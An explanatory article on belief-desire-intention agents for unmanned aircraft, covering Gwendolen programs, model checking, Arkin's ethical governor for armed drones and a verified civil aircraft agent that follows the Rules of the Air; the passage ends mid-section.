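# Belief-desire-intention agents for ethical reasoning in unmanned aircraft

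## How a BDI agent decides and how its program is checked

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions based on its beliefs about the world, its desires (goals), and its intentions (the goals it is already pursuing and the plans it has chosen for them). Engineers have used such agents to control robots, satellites and simulated unmanned aircraft. Since 2013, researchers have also extended them so that an unmanned aircraft can compare its options on ethical grounds, for instance when it has to land and every site within reach puts something at risk. These researchers also want to prove mathematically, before the aircraft flies, which option the program will choose. BDI programs suit both aims because the reasons for a choice are written in the program as statements that a person can read and a machine can search.

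The belief-desire-intention model began in philosophy with Michael Bratman, who described people as planning creatures that settle on some of their wants and plan around them, rather than weighing all of them afresh at every moment. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces the idea from Bratman to a logic by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, which gave beliefs, desires and intentions exact meanings, and then to programming languages that use them as data structures. In this account, an agent's beliefs may be partial or wrong, and its desires may conflict. Its intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit, and these must be consistent with one another. For example, an aircraft may want both to arrive early and to save fuel, but it cannot intend to climb and descend at once.

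In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an operator goes in front of a statement, so that B p means "the agent believes p", and each operator follows set rules. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the rules by their standard names. Belief follows KD45, which means that an agent believes what follows from its beliefs (K), does not believe contradictions (D), and is right about what it does and does not believe (4 and 5). Desire and intention follow only K and D. These rules are stricter than working programs, because D forbids the conflicting desires that Agiollo and Omicini allow, and K requires an agent to draw every consequence of its beliefs, which no real program does.

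The people who build these systems do not claim that aircraft software has a mind. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, call the BDI architecture "metaphorical". They use it because people already explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, which makes it a natural way to describe behaviour, and because it lets a regulator who must approve an aircraft see the reason for each high-level decision. A neural network can also act without human direction, as Fisher and his co-authors point out, but its reasons are often opaque. Making a BDI agent's reasons visible takes work, however. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that somebody has to supply all the statements and rules, and that some problems are hard to express as logical statements.

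### A plan read aloud

The civil aircraft agents in the later sections use the BDI language Gwendolen or an extension of it. Dennis and Farwer developed the language, described in *Gwendolen*, to test a toolkit for checking agent programs. A Gwendolen program lists the agent's initial beliefs, initial goals and plans. A belief is a short logical statement such as altitude(1000). In *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, Dennis (2024) distinguishes two main types of goal by what happens after the plan has run. The agent drops a perform goal as soon as it has carried out the plan. With an achieve goal, it looks for a matching belief and plans again if it finds none. Because the agent checks only its beliefs, an aircraft with a faulty altimeter could drop the goal of reaching 1,000 feet while still below it.

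Here is a plan from the program that Webster and his co-authors wrote for a simulated aircraft:

`+!a missionComplete : {B flightPhase(unknown), ¬B connectionOk} <- send(env, connect);`

The plus sign means that the agent has just acquired something, the exclamation mark means that it is a goal, and the letter "a" means that it is an achieve goal. Everything before the colon is the triggering event. The curly brackets hold the guard, the conditions under which the plan applies. In the guard, B means "the agent believes", ¬ means "not", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". The deeds follow the arrow. This plan has only one, which sends the message "connect" to the environment, the software through which the agent reaches the rest of the system. The semicolon ends the plan. So when the agent takes on the goal of completing the mission, believes that the flight phase is unknown,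 and does not believe that the connection is working, it asks for a connection.

The guard handles ignorance in two ways. For the flight phase, the agent must hold an explicit belief, written by the programmer, that the phase is unknown. The connection has no such belief, and its condition holds whenever the agent cannot find connectionOk among its beliefs or derive it from them. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) specifies that the interpreter tests guards by inference in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language. This style carries the closed-world assumption, which means the program treats as false anything it cannot show to be true.

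The closed-world assumption spares the programmer from listing everything that is not the case, but it can be dangerous. If a landing plan had the guard ¬B people(field), the guard would hold after a camera had searched the field and found nobody, but also if the camera had never pointed at the field. Some BDI languages have a second negation for things known to be false. In Gwendolen, the programmer can write an opposite belief. In a tutorial from Dennis's manual, for example, a search robot records no_rubble(X, Y) for a square it has visited. But the robot adds this record when it has reached the square and has no belief that there is rubble there, so the record still depends on the closed-world assumption.

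### One turn of the reasoning cycle

A Gwendolen interpreter runs in a loop, doing a small amount of work on each turn. For example, the search robot has just driven onto square (5, 5), where there is rubble. Its program contains the plan `+rubble(X, Y) : {B at(X, Y)} <- lift_rubble;`, where `X` and `Y` are variables.

1. The interpreter asks the environment for the current percepts, the information that the sensors deliver. It finds rubble(5, 5), which is not yet among the agent's beliefs, and creates an intention to add it. When an old percept has disappeared, it creates an intention to delete the matching belief.
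2. It turns any messages from other agents into intentions too.
3. It selects one intention to work on, taking the available ones in turn. When it reaches the new one, it carries out the deed and rubble(5, 5) becomes a belief. That change is itself an event, with no plan attached to it so far.
4. When the interpreter next comes to this event, it collects every plan whose trigger matches and whose guard holds. Here X and Y both take the value 5, and the plan applies if the agent believes at(5, 5).
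5. It chooses one of the applicable plans. By default this is the first one in the order in which the programmer wrote them.
6. It executes the top deed, lift_rubble, and goes back to the sensors.

The manual starts the loop at the selection of an intention, but the starting point makes no difference once the loop is running. The delay between perceiving and acting matters more in practice. A new percept needs at least two more turns of the loop before it can lead to an action, and Dennis warns that an agent may look for a plan before it has absorbed its latest perceptions. Her remedy is to put a do-nothing action in the plan, which gives the agent time to update its beliefs.

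Because the interpreter executes one deed at a time and moves between intentions, two sensible plans can also interfere with each other. In another of Dennis's tutorials, an alarm sounds at about the time the robot finds rubble. The robot switches on its warning lights, which is the first deed of its lifting plan. The interpreter then turns to the plan for alarms, which sends the robot to a safe square. The robot performs the second deed of the lifting plan, the lift, only after it gets there, when the rubble is two squares away. A special deed, "lock", prevents this by keeping the interpreter on one intention until a later deed unlocks it.

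If no plan applies to a change of belief, the agent ignores it, since most changes of belief require no action. If no plan applies to a new goal, the interpreter issues a warning and, unless the programmer has written a plan for failed goals, keeps searching indefinitely. Step 5 is also limited because the order of plans in a file is a poor guide to which plan is least harmful. Ethan, a later extension of Gwendolen, therefore changes how the agent selects plans.

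### Dividing the work with the flight controls

The usual design is a layered hybrid. Fisher, Dennis and Webster put an agent at the top to make discrete choices, a continuous control system such as an autopilot beneath it, and the hardware at the bottom. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there without it, so logical inference is not needed to move the rudder. The agent makes decisions again when somebody changes the destination, a fault occurs, or it detects that the control system is not behaving as expected.

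Between the layers, the system has to translate sensor data into statements the agent can reason about, and the agent's actions into control commands. Webster and his co-authors give the example of a sensor that reports another aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8 degrees and at 161.3 knots. The agent could store this exactly, as aircraft(541.2, 220.8, 161.3), round it to aircraft(540, 220, 160), or keep only the conclusion, safeSeparationFrom(aircraft). When the agent takes the action turnToHeading(0), the system sends an order to the heading control, which works out the movements needed to turn the aircraft to zero degrees.

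The coarse version loses information. If the agent holds only safeSeparationFrom(aircraft), it cannot work out how near the other aircraft is, and another component has already decided what counts as safe. But the coarse version also makes proof practical. The continuous controls have a vast, possibly infinite, number of states, whereas an agent that receives only whether a threshold has been crossed moves through a discrete set of situations. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore assign formal verification to the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation to the control system, and physical tests to the hardware.

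### Searching every possible run

The agent is verified by model checking, an automatic search of every possible execution for one that breaks a stated requirement. A traditional model checker works on a separate mathematical model of the system, which someone has to build and keep faithful to the code. A program model checker runs the program itself in a controlled environment. It tests the requirement in each state and, when more than one thing could happen next, explores each possibility. If it finds a violation, it stops and reports the steps that led there.

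Java PathFinder, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, is a model checker for Java programs. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends it to BDI languages built on Java, including Gwendolen. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presented the system as the first comprehensive approach to verifying programs in such languages.

Requirements for AJPF combine operators about time with operators about the agent. □p ("always p") means that p is true now and at every later moment, and ◇p ("eventually p") means that p is true now or at some later moment. The agent operators are B for what the agent believes, G for its goals, I for its intentions and A for the actions it takes. An exercise in Dennis's manual checks a system of two robots, one that lifts rubble and one that treats the injured. Its requirement, □¬B(medic, bad), means that at no point in any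 run does the agent called "medic" believe the statement "bad". AJPF generated 2,055 states and finished in 14 seconds without finding an error.

Larger programs take far longer to check. Webster and his co-authors say that ordinary model checkers take seconds, while program model checkers take minutes, hours or even days. Much of that time is spent on the environment, because AJPF users usually have the checker try every combination of percepts the program could receive instead of simulating the world. The result then holds however the world behaves, but ten percepts that may each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations every time the agent consults its sensors.

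Fisher, Dennis and Webster use a satellite example to show which requirements are worth stating. They verified that if the satellite notices it has left its path, it eventually forms the intention to return. Ideally, one would prove that it always believes it is on the path, but this is impossible because a leaking fuel line might push it off. To prove that the satellite gets back, they had to assume that the control system works, so that an agent which uses it to move to the path eventually believes it has arrived. When they dropped this assumption and allowed thruster faults that could not be repaired, they could still prove that eventually the satellite either always believes it is on the path or has told ground control of a problem. One of the failed proofs exposed a bug in which a message at the wrong moment made the satellite try to move to two places at once.

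These results all concern the agent's choices given its beliefs, and none shows that the beliefs are true. Fisher and his co-authors accept this limit for two reasons. First, a model of the real world is never exact, so a proof about real outcomes would only be a proof about the model. Second, we similarly judge that a person who gathers the available information and competently picks the safest option has behaved safely, even if things turn out badly. They add that safety arguments for crewed aircraft generally assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas one can inspect an agent's program and prove that the agent will try.

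That is a good argument about blame, because it separates an agent that knowingly chose a dangerous course from one that had poor information. But a person standing in the field is in equal danger either way, so somebody still has to establish separately how reliable the agent's beliefs are. Webster and his co-authors assumed for their proofs that the sensors are always accurate. They note that model checking can also deal with unreliable sensors, but leave that outside their study.

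### Ethics in the design and ethics in the program

Nothing in the machinery described so far is about right and wrong, but a BDI agent can still behave well if its programmer wrote good plans. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use a classification from the philosopher James Moor to distinguish implicitly ethical systems from explicitly ethical ones. An implicitly ethical system makes acceptable decisions because of how people specified and designed it, without considering whether an action is right. An explicitly ethical system considers this as part of making the decision. Moor's scheme also includes devices that merely have ethical effects, such as a fitness tracker that improves its user's health, and full moral agents, which can decide their own criteria of right and wrong. Dennis and Fisher say most experts think that no existing computer system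 is a full moral agent to any meaningful extent.

An implicitly ethical aircraft may well be enough for routine flight. Its designers can write a plan that keeps it a set distance from people and buildings, and the aircraft need not represent why the distance matters. But if the engine fails, landing anywhere within reach might break a rule. The designers may have foreseen some of these situations and written a plan for each, but Dennis and Fisher argue that as systems move into more changeable surroundings, it becomes harder to decide the right action for every case at design time. An explicitly ethical aircraft would represent what is at stake and how serious each kind of harm is, and would work out the least bad option during the emergency. It would still apply a standard that people gave it, so Dennis and Fisher hold the developer or operator responsible for ensuring that its reasoning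 is ethical.

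## The ethical governor for armed unmanned aircraft

Dennis and Fisher (2018) report in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that most people credit Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The group built an ethical governor for armed unmanned aircraft, a component that checks each lethal action the aircraft's control system proposes. It blocks any action that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces on a particular mission when they may or must fire.

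Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, but it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the result. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) restates his hypothesis that autonomous systems could eventually behave more humanely in battle than human soldiers.

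Arkin and his co-authors describe the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the control system and the hardware that carries out its commands. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor is not a BDI agent, because it has no goals or intentions and does not choose among plans. BDI researchers later kept the idea of testing an aircraft's options against explicit ethical statements, but changed when the test happens and how its result is used.

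### From a camera image to a blocked attack

The group tested a prototype in a simulator. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft flies a set route and may attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked zones. In one of these zones, it finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and its control system orders an attack. The group had programmed the control system to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

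The governor uses the proposed action, the output of the perception system, a stored set of constraints, and intelligence from a military network. A module called the evidence generator turns the incoming data into logical assertions. In this case, it produces four relevant assertions: the target is inside the zone, the system has identified it as an enemy, it is a group of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The evidence generator recomputes these assertions every time the control system proposes an action.

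A second module, the constraint interpreter, compares the assertions with the constraints that are active for the mission. Each constraint is a record that holds its type (prohibition or obligation), its legal origin, a description for human readers and a logical form for the machine. This is the logical form of the prohibition that decides the cemetery case:

`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

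"Discriminated" is the military term for having told an enemy apart from a civilian. Both parts are true, so the prohibition applies and the interpreter blocks the attack. The aircraft continues its mission, and the governor reports the responsible constraint to the human commander.

The law forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula derived from it forbids attacks on an enemy near such property, even with a weapon that could not damage it. Someone also has to decide what counts as near, and that decision is made in the evidence generator, outside the logic. The belief safeSeparationFrom(aircraft) in the previous section also depends on a decision made outside the logic.

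### The condition for permission

Arkin and colleagues state the governor's task in set notation. If ρ is the aircraft's response to a situation, ρ must never belong to P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, the set of unethical lethal responses. When the control system proposes a response from that set, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means not firing, or with an acceptable alternative. The definition does not settle which responses are unethical. The algorithm does that, and its test amounts to this:

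permit ⇔ D ∧ (every prohibition is false) ∧ (at least one obligation is true) ∧ R

D means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty, and R means that it has found a proportionate way to attack. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇔ means "exactly when". The algorithm starts only if someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military need. For D, the perception system classifies the object and estimates the certainty of that classification, which must reach a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the aircraft can manoeuvre for a better view.

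All the obligations require the aircraft to fire, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If none applies, the aircraft holds its fire, so it cannot make an attack that the rules allow but do not require. The prohibitions are hard constraints that no obligation can outweigh, because the interpreter tests them first and stops if one applies.

The ethical governor needs only simple logic. Arkin told Robohub that the reasoning does not have to be deep because the rules are explicit in many cases. His group thought that fields such as health care would need a richer logic of obligation and permission.

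### Civilian harm as a matter of degree

Once an attack satisfies the prohibitions and obligations, the governor estimates the harm to bystanders. Just war theory has long excused civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided they are proportionate to the military gain. The group chose a stricter principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer, which also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths.

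The program begins with the most effective weapon. It goes through every position from which that weapon would neutralise the target and discards those that violate a prohibition. For the rest, it estimates casualties and damage to buildings, and it keeps the position with the least harm. It then checks whether that harm is acceptable given the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 the prototype accepts no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at level 5 a high amount. If the harm is too great, the program tries the next weapon, and if no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack. All the values were hypothetical.

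In a second scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and the obligation to engage convoys applies. The program rejects positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It finds one from which the bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

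The program did not check whether a smaller weapon would have spared the taxi, because it minimises harm for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable. In the prototype's figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of neutralising a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while the aircraft's missile had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. Choosing the bomb can be defended on those figures, but it does not minimise harm to civilians.

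The two buildings are also protected differently. A prohibition covers the hospital however important the target is. The apartment building is safe only because the damage would be too great for a target of this importance, and at level 5 the same table would allow high collateral damage. The governor therefore combines hard constraints with a sliding scale, and most civilians who are not near a protected site depend on the scale for protection.

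### Why the check comes before the action

A few years earlier, Turilli (2007) had made a general argument for building ethics into machines in this way in *Ethical protocols design*. He asked how an organisation of people and machines could hold both to the same principles. People can break a principle and face the consequences, but for machines Turilli proposed that designers turn the principle into a precondition that must hold before the machine can perform the operation.

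Turilli's example is a camera phone that should respect privacy. If the phone only makes a noise when it takes a picture, the person in the picture has to object. The principle is built into the operation if the phone first contacts that person's own device and takes the picture only if the device allows it. Under a principle that nobody may kill, the precondition of every killing operation would always be false. The governor's condition for permission is also a precondition in Turilli's sense, but an attack can meet it.

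*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) summarises Turilli's argument but adds the premise that ethical concerns must constrain machines in advance because machines are insensitive to punishment. Turilli's own reason is that designers specify what a machine is able to do, whereas nobody can wire principles into people. The added premise is open to dispute. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should make military robots responsive to human criticism and blame, and that this will one day be possible even though such robots could not feel pain. But a robot that improves after being blamed has already carried out the wrongful attack, so the case for checking attacks beforehand holds with or without the premise.

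### What the simulations took for granted

The governor depends on accurate information about its target. Arkin and his co-authors assume that a machine can accurately tell combatants from civilians and measure its own uncertainty, and they admit that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to outperform people eventually, because machines process data faster, carry more kinds of sensor and can combine many viewpoints over a network. Their scenarios do not test this expectation because, as Dennis and Fisher point out, they supply the information about the target from the start. The cemetery case shows that the program applies a rule correctly once it has been given the facts that the people are soldiers and the place is a cemetery. Establishing those facts from the air is a separate and probably harder problem.

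The certainty threshold helps with doubtful targets but not with targets the system misidentifies with high certainty. Missing information can also either prevent an attack or permit one. If the system fails to identify a target, the aircraft holds its fire, which is the safe outcome. But if a hospital is missing from the map and the interpreter makes the closed-world assumption, the prohibition on attacking hospitals does not apply and the attack can go ahead.

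### Whose interests the governor serves

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) objects to the idea of a governor and calls it "both misleading and dangerous". He thinks the comparison with the steam engine is part of what misleads people. The owner of a steam engine does not want it to run out of control, so the governor serves the owner's interests. Matthias argues that the designers and operators of a war robot have conflicting interests, because the restraints that protect others may also interfere with what they want the robot to do.

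The design has some protection against this. Two people must give permission before anyone can change the stored laws of war, and an operator who wants to override a restriction must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review. These safeguards protect the prohibitions better than the certainty thresholds and target ratings. Mission planners set the thresholds and presumably also rate the importance of the targets. If they move a target from level 2 to level 5, the governor will permit high collateral damage where it had permitted only low, without any change to the stored laws. Matthias's objection is therefore strongest against the sliding scale.

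Another philosophical objection is that a governor does not make a robot a moral agent. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* cites Arkin's architecture as an example of less than full moral autonomy, which it says requires a machine to have its own motivations. This seems right, but it is hardly an objection to a device meant to enforce rules that people wrote, and an army might well prefer a robot without motives.

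### Single attacks and whole missions

The governor evaluates each proposed attack separately. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) criticises ethical governors in general for evaluating only single actions or short plans, because a series of individually acceptable decisions can add up to unacceptable behaviour. For example, an aircraft might make twenty attacks, each with a level of civilian harm that the table allows, and the governor would never assess the total harm.

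Arkin's wider architecture has a partial answer, a component called the ethical adaptor, which keeps a running total of "guilt". Arkin and colleagues stress that this is only a number and that the robot feels nothing. In their demonstration, an unmanned helicopter drops a bomb after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor adds 1 point for each civilian death, 50 for underestimating the casualties and 25 for underestimating the damage, then multiplies the sum by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

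0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

After the first attack kills more civilians than predicted, the guilt value exceeds the limit for the most destructive weapons, and the adaptor disables them. When a second attack, with missiles, also kills more civilians than predicted, the guilt value reaches its maximum of 100 and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance. The guilt value never falls during a mission, and only an operator's override or a review afterwards can restore the weapons.

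The weights are placeholders, but they show that the adaptor responds mostly to bad predictions. A civilian death within the permitted limit adds only 0.75 points on this mission, so it would take 134 such deaths to disable every weapon. The adaptor would soon stop an aircraft that keeps misjudging its attacks, but it would do little about one that predicts accurately and keeps causing permitted harm, which is the case Batzorig and his co-authors have in mind.

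Their alternative corrects a machine's actions as little as possible while reducing a running total of violations, which they call "mechanical guilt". In a simulation of four agents crossing a shared space, near-collisions occurred in 18.7% of time steps with no correction, 17.9% when each agent followed only its own rules, and 3.1% when the researchers added rules about the distance between pairs of agents. The criticism of governors is sound as an argument, but this experiment does little to support it, because the comparison did not include an ethical governor and the improvement came from adding rules about pairs rather than from judging behaviour over a longer period.

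### When every option is forbidden

A veto works for an armed aircraft because the aircraft nearly always has the harmless alternative of not firing. The design treats this null response as ethical by definition. That is debatable in war, where holding fire may leave somebody undefended, but the laws of war generally put the burden on the attacker.

An aircraft whose engine has failed will come down somewhere, so it cannot respond by doing nothing. If every place within reach breaks a prohibition, a governor that only vetoes will reject each landing in turn until the aircraft runs out of height. Arkin's governor can request a new plan after a veto, but this helps only if an acceptable plan exists. The search for weapons and positions does more than veto, since it picks the least harmful way of using a given weapon, but it also ends in a refusal when no option passes.

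Dennis and Fisher make a related complaint that most of the ethical systems they survey can reject or rank another component's proposals but cannot suggest better ones. One exception is a later governor from Arkin's laboratory, which is designed to take actions of its own. It is for people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles and so find it harder to show a carer how they feel. The governor monitors both patient and carer, and when it detects a sign of trouble, such as a raised voice, it steps in with a remark or a gesture.

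For civil aircraft, Dennis and colleagues instead put the governor inside a BDI agent, where it acts before the agent has chosen a plan. It selects the most ethical plan available rather than rejecting every plan with a fault, so the aircraft can always act if it has any plan. Ethical concerns become soft constraints, which the agent may violate when every alternative is worse. (Later researchers also built separate governors out of several BDI agents.) Soft constraints give a weaker guarantee than Arkin's governor, which will never permit an attack on a hospital if its evidence is correct. An agent with soft constraints is guaranteed to avoid such an attack only while a better option is available.

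## A civil aircraft agent that follows the Rules of the Air

An unmanned aircraft needs a program that follows the Rules of the Air on an ordinary flight before it can decide which rule to break in an emergency. Between 2011 and 2014, Webster and colleagues built and checked such a program at the University of Liverpool and the Virtual Engineering Centre. It flew a simulated unmanned aircraft called VEC123. The team wanted to know what evidence a manufacturer could give a regulator to show that the program makes the same decisions as a competent pilot.

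VEC123 does not represent ethical concerns, so it is at most implicitly ethical. But an agent that does reason about ethics still has to form beliefs from sensor data, and the accuracy of those beliefs limits how good its choices can be.

### The Executive and its subsystems

The Executive, the Gwendolen agent in charge of VEC123, divides a mission into eleven flight phases: waiting at the ramp (where aircraft park), taxiing, holding before the runway, lining up, standing ready for take-off, take-off, cruise, emergency avoidance, approach, landing, and taxiing to the ramp at the destination. It holds a belief about its current phase, such as flightPhase(cruise). Many plans have this belief in their guards, so the same information can lead to different deeds in different phases.

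The Executive gets its information from seven subsystems, which deal with air traffic control, nearby aircraft, the weather and closed airspace, fuel, navigation, route planning, and the condition of the vehicle. The team considered several designs and chose polling, in which the Executive checks each subsystem in turn for new information, because subsystems that could send messages at any time might overwhelm the agent.

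Polling also gives the model checker less to search. Seven subsystems can each send one message in 5,040 different orders, and the checker would have to explore every order that might change the agent's behaviour. Polling the subsystems in a fixed sequence leaves only one order. Their answers can still vary, so the checker must still explore the many combinations of percepts that make these searches slow, but it doesn't have to repeat that work for different message orders.

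The disadvantage is that the Executive gets information from a subsystem only when it polls that subsystem. It polls the detect-and-avoid sensor, which detects other aircraft, only during cruise and emergency avoidance. It therefore does not check for other aircraft during approach, when VEC123 is still in the air.

### One intruder, from the sensor to the turn

In the team's main test, VEC123 is cruising straight and level when another aircraft approaches head-on and does not change course. An earlier account by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, prints the plan that responds. In the notation used for Gwendolen above, it reads:

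`+intruderHeadOnAlertOn : {B flightPhase(X)} <- lock, -intruderHeadOnAlertOn, +flightPhase(emergencyAvoid), +store(X), send2fl(emergencyAvoidOn), unlock;`

The encounter goes like this:

1. The other aircraft comes within 20,000 feet, and the sensor sends an alert. This sensor is a simple placeholder that measures distance and does not work out whether the two aircraft will collide.
2. The alert becomes the belief intruderHeadOnAlertOn, which triggers the plan. The variable X takes the value "cruise".
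3. The Executive deletes the alert, adds the belief that it is in the emergency avoidance phase, stores "cruise" for later, and sends a message to the flight controls.
4. The flight controls turn the aircraft to the right. In the 2014 version, the route planner first calculates a path around the intruder.
5. When the intruder is more than 20,000 feet away again, a second alert triggers a plan that restores the stored phase. The aircraft turns left to rejoin its route.

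As printed, the plan adds the new flight phase without deleting the old one, so the Executive would believe it was in two phases at once. The excerpt may be incomplete, but model checking later revealed a fault elsewhere in the program caused by a leftover belief.

The information that reaches the Executive no longer includes the intruder's distance, speed or direction. The Executive responds the same way wherever the intruder comes from, and leaves the details to the route planner. This is enough for a head-on encounter, in which both aircraft must turn right, but other encounters need more information. In *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, Dubot explains that when two aircraft converge, one must give way while the other keeps its heading and speed. The right of way depends on the type of each aircraft, and an aircraft in distress has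 priority over all others. An agent that believes only that there is an intruder cannot apply these rules, so the planner would have to apply them, and proofs about the Executive would not show whether VEC123 respects rights of way.

### Who sets the thresholds

The law supplies some of the thresholds that turn VEC123's measurements into true-or-false beliefs. The British rules the team used prohibited flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure without written permission. Over a town, an aircraft had to stay 1,000 feet above the highest fixed obstacle within 600 metres. An aircraft that could not contact its destination by radio was not allowed to set off for an aerodrome in controlled airspace if the forecast there was for visibility below 10 kilometres or a cloud ceiling below 1,500 feet.

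The researchers chose other thresholds themselves. The 500-foot rule is about low flying, and the rule about other aircraft only forbids pilots from flying so close that they create a danger of collision. Webster and colleagues assumed that a safe distance from another aircraft is at least 500 feet, and applied this figure throughout the flight. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the best-known number in their results partly an interpretation of the law.

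These thresholds are applied outside the Executive. The detect-and-avoid sensor determines whether the aircraft is in danger of passing within 500 feet of something, and if so the Executive acquires the belief das(alert500). In some related BDI systems, a separate component called an abstraction engine handles all translation between the agent and the rest of the system. This makes the thresholds easier to find and inspect, but people still have to choose them.

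### A reading close to the limit

Suppose another aircraft will pass VEC123 at 490 feet. If the sensor predicts 495 feet, it sends the alert, and the Executive changes to emergency avoidance. If the sensor predicts 505 feet, only 10 feet more, it sends nothing. The Executive then forms no belief about danger, stays in cruise, and breaks the 500-foot rule without any sign of a problem.

The proofs would remain valid in both cases. The property for this rule begins with the condition that the Executive believes there is an alert. If the sensor sends no alert, that condition is false and the property holds automatically, even though the aircraft is breaking the rule.

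A safety margin helps. If the sensor sends its alert at 550 feet, it will catch the aircraft in the example, but VEC123 will also make emergency turns to avoid aircraft that would have passed legally at 540 feet. Readings near 550 feet will then be in doubt, although mistakes there are less dangerous. Using the same distance to switch an alert on and off, as the test does at 20,000 feet, creates another problem. If an intruder stays close to that distance, a noisy sensor could switch the avoidance manoeuvre on and off repeatedly. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring a greater distance to end an alert than to start one.

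The true-or-false belief also hides how doubtful the reading was. Suppose the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 feet, and nothing else is known about the distance. Then the chance that the other aircraft will really pass within 500 feet, given a reading of 505 feet, is

P(distance < 500) = Φ((500 − 505) / 20) = Φ(−0.25) ≈ 0.40

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a reading of 900 feet, the chance is practically zero. The Executive is in the same state after either reading, because it has no alert. A pilot who knew that there was a 40% chance of passing too close would probably move away.

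The 2014 proofs assumed perfect sensors, a limitation the team knew about. In the 2011 paper *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues had tried a different tool, PRISM, which calculates probabilities. They modelled a sensor that correctly identifies an approaching aircraft 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, the aircraft stays in normal flight when it should turn right. PRISM can calculate how often the aircraft will break the rule, instead of only whether it can.

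Such calculations need realistic assumptions about errors. If a sensor has three chances to detect an intruder and its errors are independent, it will miss all three only once in 8,000 encounters. But a camera blinded by low sun may miss the intruder all three times. Probabilities matter to regulators because, as Webster and colleagues note, aircraft safety requirements allow less severe failures to be more likely. A proof that assumes perfect sensors cannot show that a system meets such a requirement.

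*Verifying autonomous systems* proposes, as future work, bringing probability into the agent's decisions as well. The aim would be to prove that the agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options, rather than that it never chooses an action it believes will end badly.

### From legal rules to formulas

The Rules of the Air that the team used contain about 15,000 words. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues began the project with only three of these rules, chosen because they were clear and relevant. Many others are vague or depend on ideas such as likelihood and another pilot's intentions. By 2014, the team had a list of twenty-three properties to check.

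Seven of the properties come from the Rules of the Air. Fifteen concern airmanship, the behaviour people expect from a competent pilot whether or not a written rule requires it. The team based these on interviews with experts. (The paper lists only fourteen under this heading, but a property about fuel that appears later makes fifteen.) The remaining property is a second version of the 500-foot rule.

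Here is the property for avoiding other aircraft:

□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The formula means that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it is in the emergency avoidance phase. The team used this formula for three legal rules: aircraft meeting head-on must turn right, a commander must take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and nobody may fly close enough to another aircraft to create a danger of collision.

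The 2014 formula does not mention turning right. That part of the rule depends on the route planner and the flight controls, which the team assumed would work. The 2011 version was closer to the law, because it required the agent to believe that its direction was to the right whenever it believed that an object was approaching. The 2014 formula also sets no deadline, so an Executive that changed phase too late to avoid a collision would still satisfy it. Webster and colleagues suggest that tools for checking real-time properties could add limits such as "within 5 seconds".

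Formulas can also be stricter than the law. Under the team's formula for the weather rule, if the forecast is bad while the aircraft is waiting at the ramp, and the rule's other conditions hold, the aircraft will always be waiting at the ramp. Read literally, this grounds VEC123 forever, even if the weather clears an hour later. The error is on the safe side, but it shows why someone has to compare each formula with the rule it represents, which the model checker cannot do because it works only with the formula.

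Seven of the airmanship properties require the Executive to keep polling each of its subsystems. Others require it to have a belief about its fuel level before it taxis, cruises or begins its approach, and to change its route when part of the airspace closes. One requires it to stop trying to complete the mission once the mission is complete. A human pilot would not need to be told this, but the researchers point out that a program lacks this kind of common sense.

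### Checking a rule that contains a distance

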